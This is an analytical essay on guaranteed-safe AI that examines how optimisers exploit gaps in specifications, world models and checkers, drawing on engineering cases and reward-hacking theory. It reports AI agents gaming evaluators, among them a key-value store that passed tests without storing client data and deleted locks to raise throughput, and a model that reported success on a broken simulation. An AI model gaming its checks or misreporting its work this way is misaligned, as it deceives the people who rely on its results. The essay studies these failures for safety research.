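# What engineering specification gaps imply for guaranteed-safe AI

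## Guaranteed-safe AI and the places where a check can fall short

Guaranteed-safe AI is a family of proposals in which an AI system must carry a mathematical guarantee of safety, beyond behaving well in tests. Before anyone acts on the system's output, a separate component must prove that the output keeps to a written statement of what is safe, or put a firm limit on the chance that it won't. The proof applies to a mathematical description of the world, because nobody can write a proof about the world itself. David Dalrymple and colleagues named and defined these proposals in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024). In the same year ARIA, a British government research funder, published the thesis of its Safeguarded AI programme, which aimed to build agreement that powerful AI should be deployed only through verifiable "gatekeepers". ARIA has since revised its thinking, and the programme now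 invests in an open-source toolkit that AI agents can use to produce formally verified artifacts. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) includes "guaranteed safety by design" among its research areas.

Engineers already let software search for designs and accept the best one based on a calculation. Suppose an engineer wants a light steel bracket for a shelf. She models one load, 500 newtons pressing straight down on the tip, and asks an optimiser for the lightest shape that keeps the stress below the steel's limit. The optimiser removes metal wherever the load produces little stress and returns a thin upright blade that holds the 500 newtons at a third of the original weight. Then somebody leans on the end of the shelf, which pushes the blade sideways, and it folds. The arithmetic was correct, but the model included no sideways load. Metal that would have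 resisted one only added weight in the calculation, so the optimiser removed it.

Guaranteed-safe AI uses a proof where an engineer would use a stress calculation. Engineers encounter failures when optimisers have to satisfy simulators and tests, and the same failures may recur when an AI system has to satisfy a proof checker. If they do, it matters where they arise and what could prevent them.

### The three components

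Under Definition 3.1 in the paper by Dalrymple and colleagues, an AI system is guaranteed safe when it comes with a quantitative safety guarantee produced by a world model, a safety specification and a verifier together. The definition allows a set of world models or a probability distribution over them, and the same for specifications, when nobody can settle on just one.

The world model is a mathematical description of how the AI system's outputs affect the world. Given an output, it yields what would happen next, or the range of things that might. The safety specification states, also in mathematics, which of those effects are acceptable. The verifier compares the two and issues a proof certificate, a record of the argument that other people can audit. If $o$ is the output, $\varphi$ the specification and $\mathcal{M}$ the set of world models under consideration, a typical guarantee has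 the form

$$\text{for every } m \in \mathcal{M}: \quad \Pr_m(\varphi \text{ fails} \mid o) \le \varepsilon,$$

where $\varepsilon$ is the risk that people have agreed to tolerate.

For example, an AI system might manage cooling in an industrial plant under a specification that allows at most a 1% chance of some subsystem going above 15°C during operation.

1. The AI system proposes a control policy, a rule that sets the pumps for each possible sensor reading. Nothing in the plant changes yet.
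2. The world model supplies the consequences: how heat would move through the plant under this policy, across the weather, workloads and faults that the model includes.
3. The verifier looks for an argument that the chance of exceeding 15°C is at most 1% in every case the model allows, or checks an argument that came with the proposal.
4. If the argument holds, the policy goes into operation with its certificate, perhaps only for a fixed period. If it does not, the plant stays on a simpler controller that the operators already trust, and the AI system can propose something else.

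Nobody has to trust the AI system for this to work. In proof-carrying code, which George Necula described in 1997, an untrusted software producer supplies a proof that the code meets the customer's safety policy, and the customer checks the proof. *Cryptographic certificates of validity for trustworthy AI* (2026) proposes a similar arrangement for AI agents, in which the agent submits an action with a short certificate and the verifier checks the certificate without repeating the agent's computation.

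A refusal at step 4 carries less information than an acceptance. *Safety Is $\Pi_1$, Provability Is $\Sigma_1$* (Kang and Kim, 2026) explains that Alan Turing's work on undecidability rules out any single procedure that correctly sorts all programs into safe and unsafe. Particular programs can still have safety proofs, but the search for one may fail on a safe program, either because it stopped too early or because the theory in use contains no such proof. A verifier that refuses too much is expensive and less useful, but the dangerous errors are all among the programs it accepts.

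Dalrymple and colleagues grade the rigour of world models from level 0 to 5, specifications from 0 to 7, and verifiers from 0 to 10. A system at level 0 of the world-model scale has no explicit model. Higher levels use learned black-box simulators, then probabilistic causal models that human experts can audit, then models proven to be sound simplifications of the laws of physics. The specification scale runs from no specification to a complete encoding of everything people might want in every context, which is far beyond what anyone can write today. The verifier scale runs from no quantitative guarantee, through testing, to proof.

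Where on these scales does "guaranteed safe" begin? Definition 3.1 excludes the bottom rungs, where a component or the guarantee itself is missing. For verifiers, a co-author of the paper gives a finer answer in a reply to critics, *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, which distinguishes three kinds of proof:

- A yes-or-no proof settles a plain statement, for instance that two subsystems will never operate at the same time.
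- A proof of a sound bound (verifier levels 8 and 9) establishes that a probability is certainly no higher than some number. The 1% limit in the cooling example is of this kind.
- A proof of convergence (levels 6 and 7) shows that a running estimate will arrive at a correct bound if the computation continues long enough. The figure on the screen today may be wrong, because the computation may have missed some way for things to go badly, but it deserves more trust as computing time accumulates.

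According to this account, testing and red-teaming, in which people look for examples of unsafe behaviour, are not enough. They cannot cover every input or every future environment, so they give no rigorous bound on what happens in untested cases.

### What a proof certificate establishes

A proof can cover infinitely many cases without visiting them. Kang and Kim write $\mathsf{Viol}(P, x, s)$ for the statement that program $P$, after $s$ steps on input $x$, has done something the specification forbids. Safety is then

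$$\mathsf{Safe}(P) := \forall x\, \forall s\; \neg \mathsf{Viol}(P, x, s).$$

Each passed test confirms one instance of this, for one $x$ and one $s$. A proof usually relies on an invariant, a property that holds in every starting state, that every step of the program preserves, and that rules out a violation. For example, suppose a counter starts at 0 and goes up by 2 at each step, and the specification says it must never show 7. The invariant is that the counter is even. Zero is even, adding 2 to an even number gives an even number, and 7 is odd, so the counter will never show 7, no matter how many steps it takes.

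The certificate, then, establishes that one precise statement follows from certain premises. Kang and Kim list four conditions that must also hold for the deployed system to be safe. The verifier must accept only genuine proofs, the logical theory behind the proof must be consistent, the definitions must capture what people mean by safety, and the model must match the deployed system. These conditions form the proof's trust boundary, the list of assumptions it relies on but does not check.

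Consistency is the least worrying item, and it is enough to ensure that a program proved safe is safe. Suppose a theory proves $\mathsf{Safe}(P)$ although $P$ is unsafe. Then some input $x_0$ produces a violation after some number of steps $s_0$. Running the program that far is a finite calculation, and any theory strong enough for this work can reproduce a finite calculation, so the theory also proves that the violation occurs. It has then proved a statement and its negation, which a consistent theory cannot do. No consistent theory of this strength can prove its own consistency, by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, so consistency has to be assumed, but ordinary mathematics relies on the same assumption.

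The verifier's soundness has been a bigger problem. In Lean, a programming language for proofs, a program called the kernel checks every step. Kang and Kim report that Lean 4.32.1 fixed a kernel flaw found with the help of an OpenAI model. Version 4.34.0 fixed three more soundness problems that OpenAI had reported after adversarial testing with AI, and an OpenAI agent had found two separate ways to prove a falsehood using one of them. Developers can fix such flaws, and a second, independent checker can catch many of them. But the claim that the current kernel accepts only valid proofs covers every possible input, and it has no certificate.

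Critics of guaranteed-safe AI have pressed hardest on whether the model matches the world. In an essay that *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* quotes at length, Andrew Dickson gives the example of the Perseverance Mars lander. The guarantee covered the internal logic of the onboard software but not the physical process of landing, and a short circuit could still have ended the mission. The reply accepts that every guarantee is about a model and that no model is perfect, but argues that a model can be accurate without being exact if it is cautious enough to allow for everything the real system might do. That may well be right where someone can build such a model, but it concedes that the strength of the guarantee now depends on a judgement the verifier cannot make.

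### Specification gap, model gap, checking gap

Krentsel, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Reality Is the Final Verifier*, sort these failures by where they enter. Their subject is software that AI agents write, but the scheme fits a bracket equally well. An evaluator is any procedure that scores or accepts a design, such as a simulator, a test suite or a proof checker. In their notation a design $P$ gets through when

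$$E(P, R, M) = \text{pass},$$

where $E$ is the evaluator, $R$ the written requirements and $M$ the model of the environment. Behind $R$ stands what people intended, which has no authoritative written form. Behind $M$ stands the real world.

A specification gap, which Krentsel and colleagues call the requirement gap, is a difference between what the written specification requires and what people intended. The engineer's specification limited the stress in the steel but left out stiffness, so it would have allowed a bracket that never breaks but sags until the books slide off. Gaps can come from omissions like this one or from ambiguity. For example, "prioritise VIP traffic" can mean one thing to a networking team and another to the billing department. Requirements can also conflict, or go out of date as people change their minds.

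A model gap is a difference between the model and the real world that affects the outcome. Every model leaves things out, but most omissions are harmless, such as the colour of the shelf, which doesn't affect the bracket. The missing sideways push is a model gap because the model included only one load and the house had others. This classification depends partly on where the engineer listed her loads. If she had listed them in the specification, the missing push would be a specification gap.

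A checking gap, which Krentsel and colleagues call an evaluation gap, occurs when the evaluator accepts a design that violates the written specification within the model. If the stress calculation had used too coarse a grid and missed a peak at an inside corner, the bracket could crack under the load the engineer specified.

One real design can involve more than one gap. A key-value store is a database that saves a value under a name and returns it on request. Krentsel and colleagues describe an agent that was asked to make one faster. It reported roughly six times the throughput, and its version passed every correctness test. But that version never stored the values clients supplied. It kept only the seed from which the benchmark generated its test values and recomputed each value on demand. The requirements did not include storing arbitrary values, and the modelled workload contained only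 predictable ones. A more realistic workload would have narrowed the model gap, and adding the missing requirement would have been a separate fix.

A specification gap can also cause a failure on its own. In another of their cases, an optimiser had to balance the load among "experts", the parts of a large AI model that share its work. It improved its score by sending some experts no work. This result can be explained without any mistake about the environment.

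For a fixed specification and a fixed model, a sound formal proof closes the checking gap, because it covers every execution that the model admits. It cannot close the specification gap or the model gap, which concern whether the specification and the model were the right ones to write down, because any proof has to start from both. Proving safety against an attempted complete specification of the real world does not help either, since that specification is another model, and somebody has to ask what it leaves out. Krentsel and colleagues conclude that in an open and changing world nobody can generally certify either of these gaps as closed, and they propose to keep narrowing both with evidence from deployment. The conditions that Kang and Kim list correspond to the same three gaps. A sound verifier and a consistent theory protect against the checking gap, adequate definitions against the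 specification gap, and a faithful model against the model gap.

Krentsel and colleagues give an exception, an 8-bit adder, which is a circuit that must output $(x + y) \bmod 256$ for every pair of 8-bit inputs. There are 65,536 such pairs, the rule captures exactly what people want, and Boolean logic describes the circuit completely at that level. Both outer gaps can therefore close for this one property, but they reopen if the adder's timing, power consumption or behaviour in the heat also matters. Guaranteed-safe AI is easier to achieve the more its applications resemble the adder, and a proposal to govern an AI system's effects on a city or an economy resembles it very little.

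### Proxy gaming and ordinary bugs

A specification gap does harm only when a design has a flaw that the specification fails to rule out, and such flaws arise in different ways. For example, programs that do several things at once use locks to stop two processes from altering the same data at the same time. Without a lock there can be a race, in which the result depends on which process reaches the data first. If a programmer leaves a race in the code by oversight and the tests miss it, the race is an ordinary undetected bug that didn't help the code get accepted.

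Krentsel and colleagues consider an agent that is told to raise throughput and deletes the locks. The program runs faster without them, and the test workload never triggers the race, so the evaluator scores this version above the careful one. This is proxy gaming, in which an optimiser selects a design because it does well on the evaluator in a way that fails the intended purpose. Krentsel and colleagues call it reward hacking, but they use that term only for designs that exploit a specification gap or a model gap. Proxy gaming also includes a search that exploits a faulty checker, for instance by reaching a flaw in a proof kernel.

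An AI system doesn't need a motive to exploit a gap in its specification. Krentsel and colleagues mention a cleaning robot rewarded for the amount of dust it collects. It may tip its dirt back onto the floor and sweep it up again simply because that increases its reward.

This distinction affects how much an engineer can learn from a good record. When defects arise by accident, auditing a sample of accepted designs gives a fair idea of how common they are. When the search selects for defects, the same audit can mislead, because its result holds only for searches of about the same strength. A stronger search, such as one that compares a million candidates instead of a hundred, is more likely to find a design whose defect raises its score, and it will tend to return that design. The bracket had this kind of defect, since every gram removed from the unmodelled side improved its score.

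## Engineering designs that satisfied the evaluator but not the engineer

The shelf bracket is an invented example, but real designs like it appeared early in the history of automated search. In the 1990s Adrian Thompson at the University of Sussex used artificial evolution to configure a reprogrammable chip to tell a 1 kHz tone from a 10 kHz tone. He scored every candidate on the physical chip rather than in a simulator. The winning circuit worked, but some of the cells it relied on had no wired connection to the output, and it did worse when he moved it to another part of the same chip. The circuit depended on the physical quirks of one patch of silicon. This is a model gap even though the evaluator was real hardware, because Thompson used one patch to represent every place where the circuit might run. Joel Lehman and colleagues later collected many similar cases in *The Surprising Creativity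 of Digital Evolution*.

More recent cases come from problems closer to industrial practice. Many include a stricter evaluation after the search, which shows how much of the improvement was real.

### A stent optimised without crimping

A stent is a small tubular scaffold that holds a narrowed blood vessel open. A laser cuts it from a thin metal tube as rings of zigzag struts. A tool then crimps, or squeezes, it onto a balloon, and a catheter carries it to the narrowing, where the balloon inflates and bends the struts open. Most of the strain occurs in the bends, which engineers call crowns. A magnesium stent dissolves in the body over time, but magnesium stretches less before it fails than the alloys used in permanent stents, so the strain in the crowns largely determines whether the stent is damaged.

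In *AI agents can redesign engineering parts*, Starostina, Hermann and colleagues (2026) gave OpenAI's language model GPT-6 Astra a magnesium stent to redesign. Working as an agent, the model wrote design files that could set about 1,650 values of the stent's geometry, received the results of each simulation and analysed them with its own code. It was limited to fifteen simulations of about two hours each, including one of the original design.

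The evaluator was a finite-element model, which divides a part into small elements and calculates the strain in each. To keep the runs short, the team used a reduced model that simulated expanding the laser-cut stent with a rigid cylinder and letting it spring back. This model left out crimping and did not track damage. The agent had to lower the 90th percentile of the strains in the stent's 60 crowns. Its designs also had to open as wide as the original, without shortening more during expansion or using more metal.

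The agent lowered this strain by 26% in pilot sessions, while the team was still developing the method, and by 32% in a fresh run with the finished tools. One of the pilot designs, about 25% better than the original in the reduced model, also went through a fuller model. Dirk Steglich, who had helped to build that model for this very stent, ran both designs through crimping, release and expansion, with damage accumulating along the way. The agent never saw this model. Starostina and colleagues report these differences:

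| Measure in the fuller model | Agent's design against the original |
|---|---|
| 90th percentile of crown strain | 14% lower |
| Strain in the most strained crown | 24% lower |
| Damage at the worst spot, at full expansion | 63% lower |
| Stent diameter at which that spot began to fail | 16.1 mm instead of 15.2 mm |
| Share of the metal past the damage threshold | 8.6% instead of 7.0% |
| Force needed for crimping | about 16% higher |
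| Facing crown tips at full crimp | touched |

The improvement was real but smaller than in the reduced model, and it had drawbacks. The drop from 25% to 14% does not measure the effect of crimping alone, because the fuller model also used a different magnesium alloy.

The extra crimping force and the touching tips result from a model gap. The reduced model did not simulate crimping, so neither problem could affect a score or break a limit. The larger share of damaged metal results from a specification gap. The objective measured the strain in the worst crowns, and the design reduced that strain by spreading it through more of the metal. Even a perfect simulation would not have prevented this without a limit on the amount of damaged metal.

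An engineer could still prefer the new design because its weakest point lasts longer, but she would need the fuller results to make that choice. A formal proof that the design met every limit in the reduced model would have been valid, but it would not have covered the crimping force or the tips.

Starostina and colleagues had closed some loopholes in advance, including one created by percentage limits. The original stent is 38.74 mm long and shortens by 1.33 mm, or 3.43%, when it expands. A stent 2 mm longer that shortens by the same 1.33 mm loses only 3.27% of its length, so it would score better on a percentage limit. The team therefore set every limit as an absolute value or as the original design's own value.

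In an early test, the researchers asked GPT-6 Astra for a design in a single reply, without tools, and varied the prompt. Three of the prompts described the part as a stent, and two of the three answers made it longer. A percentage limit on shortening would reward that change, and the team cites it as the reason for the absolute limit. It isn't evidence that the model was aiming at the percentage. The agent later found that longer legs between the crowns lower the strain, which is a legitimate reason to lengthen a stent. In the fresh run, the best design was 0.4 mm longer than the original and met the absolute limit, with 1.20 mm of shortening.

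Another prompt in the same test gave the numbers without the physics, so the model could not identify the part. Three fixed points keep the simulated stent from drifting, but they also put an artificial load on the six crowns next to them. The model moved a link away from one of these crowns in response to strain that a real stent would not have there. The resulting design shortened 66% more, with no gain.

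Tosca, a conventional industrial optimiser that reshapes a part by moving the surface points of its mesh, ran into trouble on the same stent. The team told it to lower the peak stress on the surfaces it was free to move, and kept small patches near the links and supports fixed. Tosca's target fell by 39%. Meanwhile, strain built up in the fixed patches, which the target did not cover, until one element reached 2.7 times the strain at which the material data end. Past the end of the data, the model holds stress constant, so further strain added no stress. Omitting the patches from the target is a specification gap, and the flat stress curve is a model gap. Both came to light because a separate script scored every design on the crown strains, which had improved by 10% at the third simulation and then got worse.

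Starostina and colleagues do not conclude that Tosca is unsuited to the task. An expert might have chosen a better target. Also, when Tosca started from a design that GPT-6 Astra had already changed, it lowered the crown strain by a further 14% while staying within every limit.

In all of these runs, people had written and checked the simulation. The researchers also had language models write one for a simple metal bar whose best shape is known. Five of six models produced a working study in most of their sessions. The weakest, Qwen 3.5, did so in only one of nine. In three other sessions, it accepted a simulation that ran but measured the wrong thing, for instance because the pulling force was zero, and reported success. These were ordinary bugs rather than proxy gaming, since no search had selected them. They still matter for guaranteed-safe AI because an AI system that helps write the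 world model can make the same kind of mistake before verification begins.

### Structures that exploit the mesh

Topology optimisation determines where in a given region to put material and where to leave holes. The program divides the region into elements, makes each one solid or empty, and calculates how the whole performs. Without added constraints, it often returns a fine checkerboard of solid and empty elements. *Modular-topology optimization of structures and mechanisms with free material design and clustering* (2021) notes that finite-element analyses often wrongly rate this pattern as structurally more efficient.

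Pimanov and Oseledets (2017), in *Regularization of topology optimization problem by the FEM a posteriori error estimator*, explain why such patterns score well. Their example is a plate with heat spread evenly over it, and the optimiser has to place a fixed amount of conducting material so that the plate stays as cool as possible on average. Let $k$ be the layout, $u$ the exact temperature and $u_h$ the approximation on the mesh. The true cost is $\Phi(k)$ and the calculated cost is $\Phi_h(k)$. Then

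$$\Phi(k) = \Phi_h(k) + \lVert u - u_h \rVert_a^2 ,$$

where the last term is the squared size of the approximation error, measured as an energy.

To prove this, let $a(v,w)$ be the energy product of two temperature fields, so that the squared error is $a(u-u_h,\,u-u_h)$. The equations that define the exact and approximate solutions give $a(u,u) = \Phi$, $a(u,u_h) = \Phi_h$ and $a(u_h,u_h) = \Phi_h$. Expanding the squared error then gives $\Phi - 2\Phi_h + \Phi_h = \Phi - \Phi_h$.

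A square is never negative, so the calculated cost is never higher than the true cost. A program that minimises $\Phi_h$ is therefore minimising the true cost minus the error, and a layout can score well either because it is cool or because its temperature is hard to calculate accurately. Checkerboards are hard to calculate because the temperature changes abruptly at every corner. When Pimanov and Oseledets recalculated one checkerboard on finer and finer meshes, its calculated cost rose from 0.076 to 0.100 as the number of elements grew 256-fold, and it was still rising. The true cost of that layout is therefore at least 32% above the score that made it look good.

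A different mesh can remove the checkerboard pattern. *HoneyTop90* (2022) compares beams optimised with four-sided elements and with six-sided elements, without the filters that engineers normally use to suppress checkerboards. The pattern appeared with the four-sided elements but not with the six-sided ones, which never meet only at a corner. *Numerical analysis of the SIMP model for the topology optimization problem* (2022) traces checkerboards to artificial stiffness that simple elements add to the calculation.

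This is a checking gap: the equations of heat flow and the request for a cool plate are both right, but the calculation misjudges the layout. The heat problem also has a specification gap, which better arithmetic would not close. More and smaller holes really do lower the average temperature, so with no minimum hole size there is always a slightly better layout, and the holes eventually become too small for any factory to make.

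Pimanov and Oseledets remove the checkerboards by adding an estimate of the calculation error to the cost, so that a layout no longer scores better because it is hard to calculate accurately. They would have preferred to minimise a guaranteed upper limit on the true cost, which is close to what a verifier must provide in guaranteed-safe AI. The theory gives such a limit, but it includes a constant for which they had no usable value.

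The problem also occurs in commercial software. Starostina and colleagues ran an example that comes with Tosca, in which the program reshapes the edge of a hole in a plate to reduce stress. On Tosca's own mesh, with sixteen elements around a quarter of the hole, the best design had a peak stress of 95.5 megapascals. On a mesh six times finer, the same design had a peak of 109.4 megapascals, because it had a sharp step that the coarse mesh could not resolve. Even so, the design was 36% better than the original round hole.

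### Airfoils tuned to one flight condition

Designers of airfoils, the cross-sections of wings, usually want a high ratio of lift to drag. *NeuralFoil* (2025), which presents a machine-learning model for analysing airfoils, calls design optimisation "an adversarial process", in which the optimiser exploits the model's errors as well as the physics.

An optimiser can produce a poor airfoil even when the physics in its evaluator is correct. Air flowing over a wing can separate from the surface and reattach further back, leaving a bubble that adds drag. According to *NeuralFoil*, optimisers tend to fill in the space where the bubble would form. This helps at the speed and angle used in the calculation, but makes the airfoil much worse under other conditions, where the bubble would form elsewhere. As with the bracket's single load, whether this is a specification gap or a model gap depends on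 which of the two should include the list of conditions.

Designers can address this by optimising over a range of conditions. *Robust Airfoil Design Optimization via a Bilevel Model-Based Methodology* (2026) compares airfoils each optimised for a single combination of speed and angle with one optimised for a whole range. The airfoil optimised for the range had consistently better lift-to-drag ratios across the test conditions, with little variation.

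Solver errors add to the problem. *Airfoil optimization using Design-by-Morphing with minimized design-space dimensionality* (2025) warns that XFOIL, a standard program for preliminary airfoil design, can produce physically irrelevant results even when the calculation has converged. XFOIL also treats the flow as two-dimensional, which leaves out the losses at the tips of a real wing, so its lift-to-drag ratios can be far too high for an actual aircraft.

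### Learned surrogates

A full flow calculation for an aircraft can take hours, so engineers often train a neural network, called a surrogate, on past calculations and let the optimiser query it instead. *ShapeBench* (Fazliani, Chawla et al., 2026) contains 103 aerodynamic design tasks with surrogates and, where possible, a slower solver to check the winning designs.

Fazliani and colleagues' airfoil tasks use NeuralFoil as the surrogate and XFOIL as the check. In ordinary flow, NeuralFoil's drag figures differ from XFOIL's by as little as 0.37% on average. But when the task was only to maximise lift over drag at one flight condition, the optimisers produced shapes for which NeuralFoil's confidence in its predictions was close to zero. These shapes had predicted ratios of 400 to 700, which the paper describes as aerodynamically meaningless.

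The team then added constraints, including minimum thicknesses and a confidence above 0.90. After a final refinement, four different optimisation methods now agreed on a lift-to-drag ratio of about 360, but XFOIL gave about 327 for the same shapes, roughly 9% less. NeuralFoil's average error was a poor guide to its error on the winning design. Fazliani and colleagues say the difference arose because dividing lift by drag amplifies errors and because the best designs lay at the edge of the region where NeuralFoil is reliable. They also had to tighten the limit on the wing's tendency to pitch, because NeuralFoil's error there could have let through designs that break the original limit in XFOIL.

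Constraints helped less in designing a blended-wing aircraft, whose body and wings form one continuous shape. When the team asked for low total drag, all the optimisers converged on a very short, stubby aircraft with a predicted drag coefficient of 0.003 to 0.004, compared with 0.027 for a reference design. The drag from producing lift should alone have exceeded the predicted pressure drag for such a stubby wing. When the team ruled out stubby shapes and ran the search again, the predicted drag doubled but remained implausibly low. The optimisers had moved to a different extreme, with at least four of the ten design settings at their limits. Fazliani and colleagues conclude that such adjustments changed which corner of the design space the search exploited but did not stop the exploitation.

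That result shows the risk of repairing a specification one failure at a time. The added rule was sensible and excluded the design that had prompted it, but the surrogate had other errors, and the search found one.

In the case of a passenger car, the optimisers returned drag coefficients as low as 0.065, when most production cars are above 0.2, and the rear of the car drooped towards the road. The surrogate was trained on 12,000 simulations that another group had run under a restricted licence, so the team had no flow solver to test the new shapes. An automatic plausibility check passed the design because it accepted any drag coefficient between 0 and 1.5. The design came under suspicion after geometry checks found 16 of the 20 settings at or near their limits and a language model reviewed the evidence and pictures of the airflow. The evidence that the optimisers exploited the surrogate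 is strong but indirect.

These failures count as checking gaps if the surrogate is a shortcut for solving known flow equations. In guaranteed-safe AI, a learned network might be the world model, as on the lower levels of the scale Dalrymple and colleagues propose. The same error would then be a model gap, and a verifier could correctly prove that the stubby aircraft has a drag coefficient below 0.004 in that model.

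### Chip placement

A chip contains large modules, such as blocks of memory, and a great many small logic cells. A placement program decides where they all go. Engineers judge the finished chip by its power consumption, speed and area, but they learn these only after several later steps, which distribute the clock signal, route the wires and repair the timing. Placement programs therefore usually minimise an estimate of the total wirelength. For each group of pins that a wire must connect, the estimate takes half the perimeter of the smallest rectangle around them:

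$$\text{wirelength} \approx \sum_{e} \Big( \max_{i \in e} x_i - \min_{i \in e} x_i + \max_{i \in e} y_i - \min_{i \in e} y_i \Big),$$

where $e$ runs over the groups and $(x_i, y_i)$ is the position of pin $i$.

Shorter wires generally save power and time. But a chip can run only as fast as its slowest signal path allows, and total wirelength gives a micrometre on that path the same weight as a micrometre anywhere else. *Benchmarking End-To-End Performance of AI-Based Chip Placement Algorithms* (2024) follows placements through to the end of the design process. On a processor design called ariane133, the placement program AutoDMP reduced the wirelength, and the chip was smaller and used less power but had worse timing. The later steps had inserted fewer buffers (small circuits that strengthen a signal along its way), which saved area and power but left the critical signals late.

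This is a specification gap because the program measured wirelength correctly, but wirelength was only part of what the engineers wanted. *BBOPlace-Bench* (2025) includes an evaluation of power, performance and area because wirelength may not reflect them accurately. *PPAPlace* (2026) trains a model to predict the final measures at the placement stage. Even then, measurements from an intermediate step are useful for training only if they rank placements in the same order as measurements from the finished chip.

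Wirelength can also be a good guide. *See it to Place it* (2026) presents VeoPlace, which uses a vision-language model to help arrange the large modules. In a test on four chip designs, a version of VeoPlace had the shortest routed wires on three. It had the smallest area and the best or tied-best total for late signals on all four.

### Designs that transferred well

Other searches on imperfect models have produced designs that still performed well when evaluated more accurately. In *Physical Design using Differentiable Learned Simulators*, Allen, Lopez-Guevara and colleagues (2022) trained neural networks to imitate physics simulators, optimised designs on the networks, and tested the designs on the original simulators. Their airfoil designs had drag coefficients between 0.01898 and 0.01919, compared with 0.01902 for DAFoam, a specialised solver.

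Another of their tasks was to shape tools that catch or steer water. The network had trained only on scenes with one to four straight ramps, while the task called for curved tools with many joints, so the optimiser could have exploited errors far from the training data. The tools designed with the network still beat those from a different search that used the original simulator throughout, by 3.9% to 37.5% on average, depending on the task. The network let the optimiser calculate which small change would improve a design, and this advantage outweighed the network's errors. Allen and colleagues suspect that the network coped with unfamiliar shapes because it had learned local rules for how water meets a surface. In a few cases it was more realistic than the simulator it imitated, in which water particles sometimes got stuck between the joints.

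The airfoil tasks in *ShapeBench* also include a success. When the goal was low average drag at six levels of lift, NeuralFoil and XFOIL agreed to within 0.5% on the best designs from the top four methods and ranked them in the same order. NeuralFoil was the same surrogate that had led optimisers to lift-to-drag ratios of 400 to 700. This time, each design had to work under six conditions and stay within the network's region of confidence in all of them. The objective also didn't divide lift by drag, so the comparison doesn't show how much each change contributed. Improving the model itself can also help, as *Uncertainty-Aware Data-Based Method for Fast and Reliable Shape Optimization* (2026) found for airfoils designed using a learned model to predict the onset of buffeting.

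In most of these successes, the stricter evaluator was another simulator, and for Allen and colleagues it was the one that had supplied the training data. The results show that the designs did not depend on the network's errors, but they do not establish how the designs would perform in water or in a wind tunnel.

### Why the cases give no failure rate

A collection of cases cannot show how often optimised designs fail in these ways. That would require counting all the designs that people optimised, including the many that worked and that nobody wrote about. Surprising failures are more likely to be published, and Lehman and colleagues asked for surprising stories. Failures can also be undercounted, because people notice them only if somebody applies a stricter check. If the drooping car's drag had been only slightly too low, it might have passed as a good result.

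Failures are difficult to count even within a single study. On the blended-wing aircraft, several optimisers found the same flaw in the same surrogate, which could count as one failure or several. The stent is a success if judged by its worst spot but a failure if judged by its crimping force. With NeuralFoil, the result was nonsense, a 9% error or a 0.5% error, depending on how the engineers posed the task, so a failure rate for "optimisation on NeuralFoil" would mostly reflect how carefully they posed it.

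To measure a meaningful failure rate, researchers would have to choose the tasks and define failure before the search begins, then apply the stricter check to every accepted design. *ShapeBench* comes closest, but it lacks the stricter check for some of its tasks. Its rate would also apply to aerodynamic design with a given set of optimisers, whereas a verifier for an AI system's actions would face different models and probably a much stronger search.

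## Theoretical arguments on whether the lesson carries over

The engineering cases give no failure rate that anyone could apply to guaranteed-safe AI, so the case for carrying their lesson over has to rest on why they happened. In outline it runs:

1. A search that favours high scores tends to find designs that score well because of a gap in the evaluator.
2. A safety specification together with a world model is an evaluator.
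3. Nobody can show that its specification gaps and model gaps are closed.
4. Therefore a strong enough AI system will tend to get unsafe outputs accepted.

The conclusion doesn't quite follow, because a gap that nobody can rule out may not exist, or may lie where nothing steers the search. The argument also needs the premise that the AI system does better by exploiting the gap, which critics deny in some of the best replies.

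### Whether searches find the gaps

Proponents and sceptics of guaranteed-safe AI mostly agree that the problem of specification gaps carries over from engineering to advanced AI. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) lists the difficulty of writing down what people intend among the reasons to worry about advanced AI. Steve Omohundro, a co-author of that paper, writes in a comment under *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* that powerful AI systems are likely to find and exploit every safety or security vulnerability. He takes this as a reason to insist on proofs, but a sceptic can infer from it that the same systems will find whatever the specification left out.

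People usually state the underlying idea as Goodhart's law, after the economist Charles Goodhart: "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". Three papers that Dalrymple and colleagues cite formalize the law mathematically, each under its own assumptions.

Simon Zhuang and Dylan Hadfield-Menell, in *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2020), study an objective that leaves something out. People care about several features of the world and want more of each, but the features draw on shared resources and the objective mentions only some of them. An optimiser then takes resources from the omitted features, because in its calculation they are worth nothing. Suppose a gardener has 10 units of water, gives $x$ to the tomatoes and the rest to the trees, and values the result at

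$$U(x) = \ln x + \ln(10 - x).$$

A watering system rewarded only for tomatoes keeps raising $x$. As $x$ goes from 1 to 5, $U$ rises from 2.2 to 3.2. After that, the trees lose more than the tomatoes gain. $U$ is back to 2.2 at $x = 9$ and down to −2.3 at $x = 9.99$, and it falls without limit as the trees' share approaches zero.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell find that every incomplete objective leads to this kind of collapse when the losses from neglecting a feature have no limit and the optimiser never stops. They also find that people can do better if they revise the objective along the way, or if the objective accounts for the whole state of the world, for instance by discouraging changes to anything it doesn't otherwise mention.

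A proxy can also mention everything and get the weights wrong. Joar Skalse and colleagues, in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (2022), ask when such a proxy is safe to optimise no matter how hard anyone pushes. They call a proxy unhackable if no change of policy can raise the expected proxy reward while lowering the expected true reward. In reinforcement learning, where a system learns from rewards, the expected reward of a policy $\pi$ is

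$$J_R(\pi) = \sum_{s,a} d_\pi(s,a)\, R(s,a),$$

where $d_\pi(s,a)$ measures how often the policy takes action $a$ in state $s$. Each reward function $R$ is therefore a direction in the space of these frequencies, and a policy earns more the further it lies in that direction. If the proxy and the true reward point in different directions, some small step goes forwards along one and backwards along the other. A system that can choose among all policies, including ones that randomise, can take that step. So an unhackable proxy has to rank the policies exactly as the true reward does, unless one of the two is constant and ranks nothing.

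That rules out nearly every proxy anyone would write, but it proves only that a bad trade exists, and a given optimiser may never make it. The result also depends on the range of policies available, since a finite set can allow imperfect proxies that cannot be hacked.

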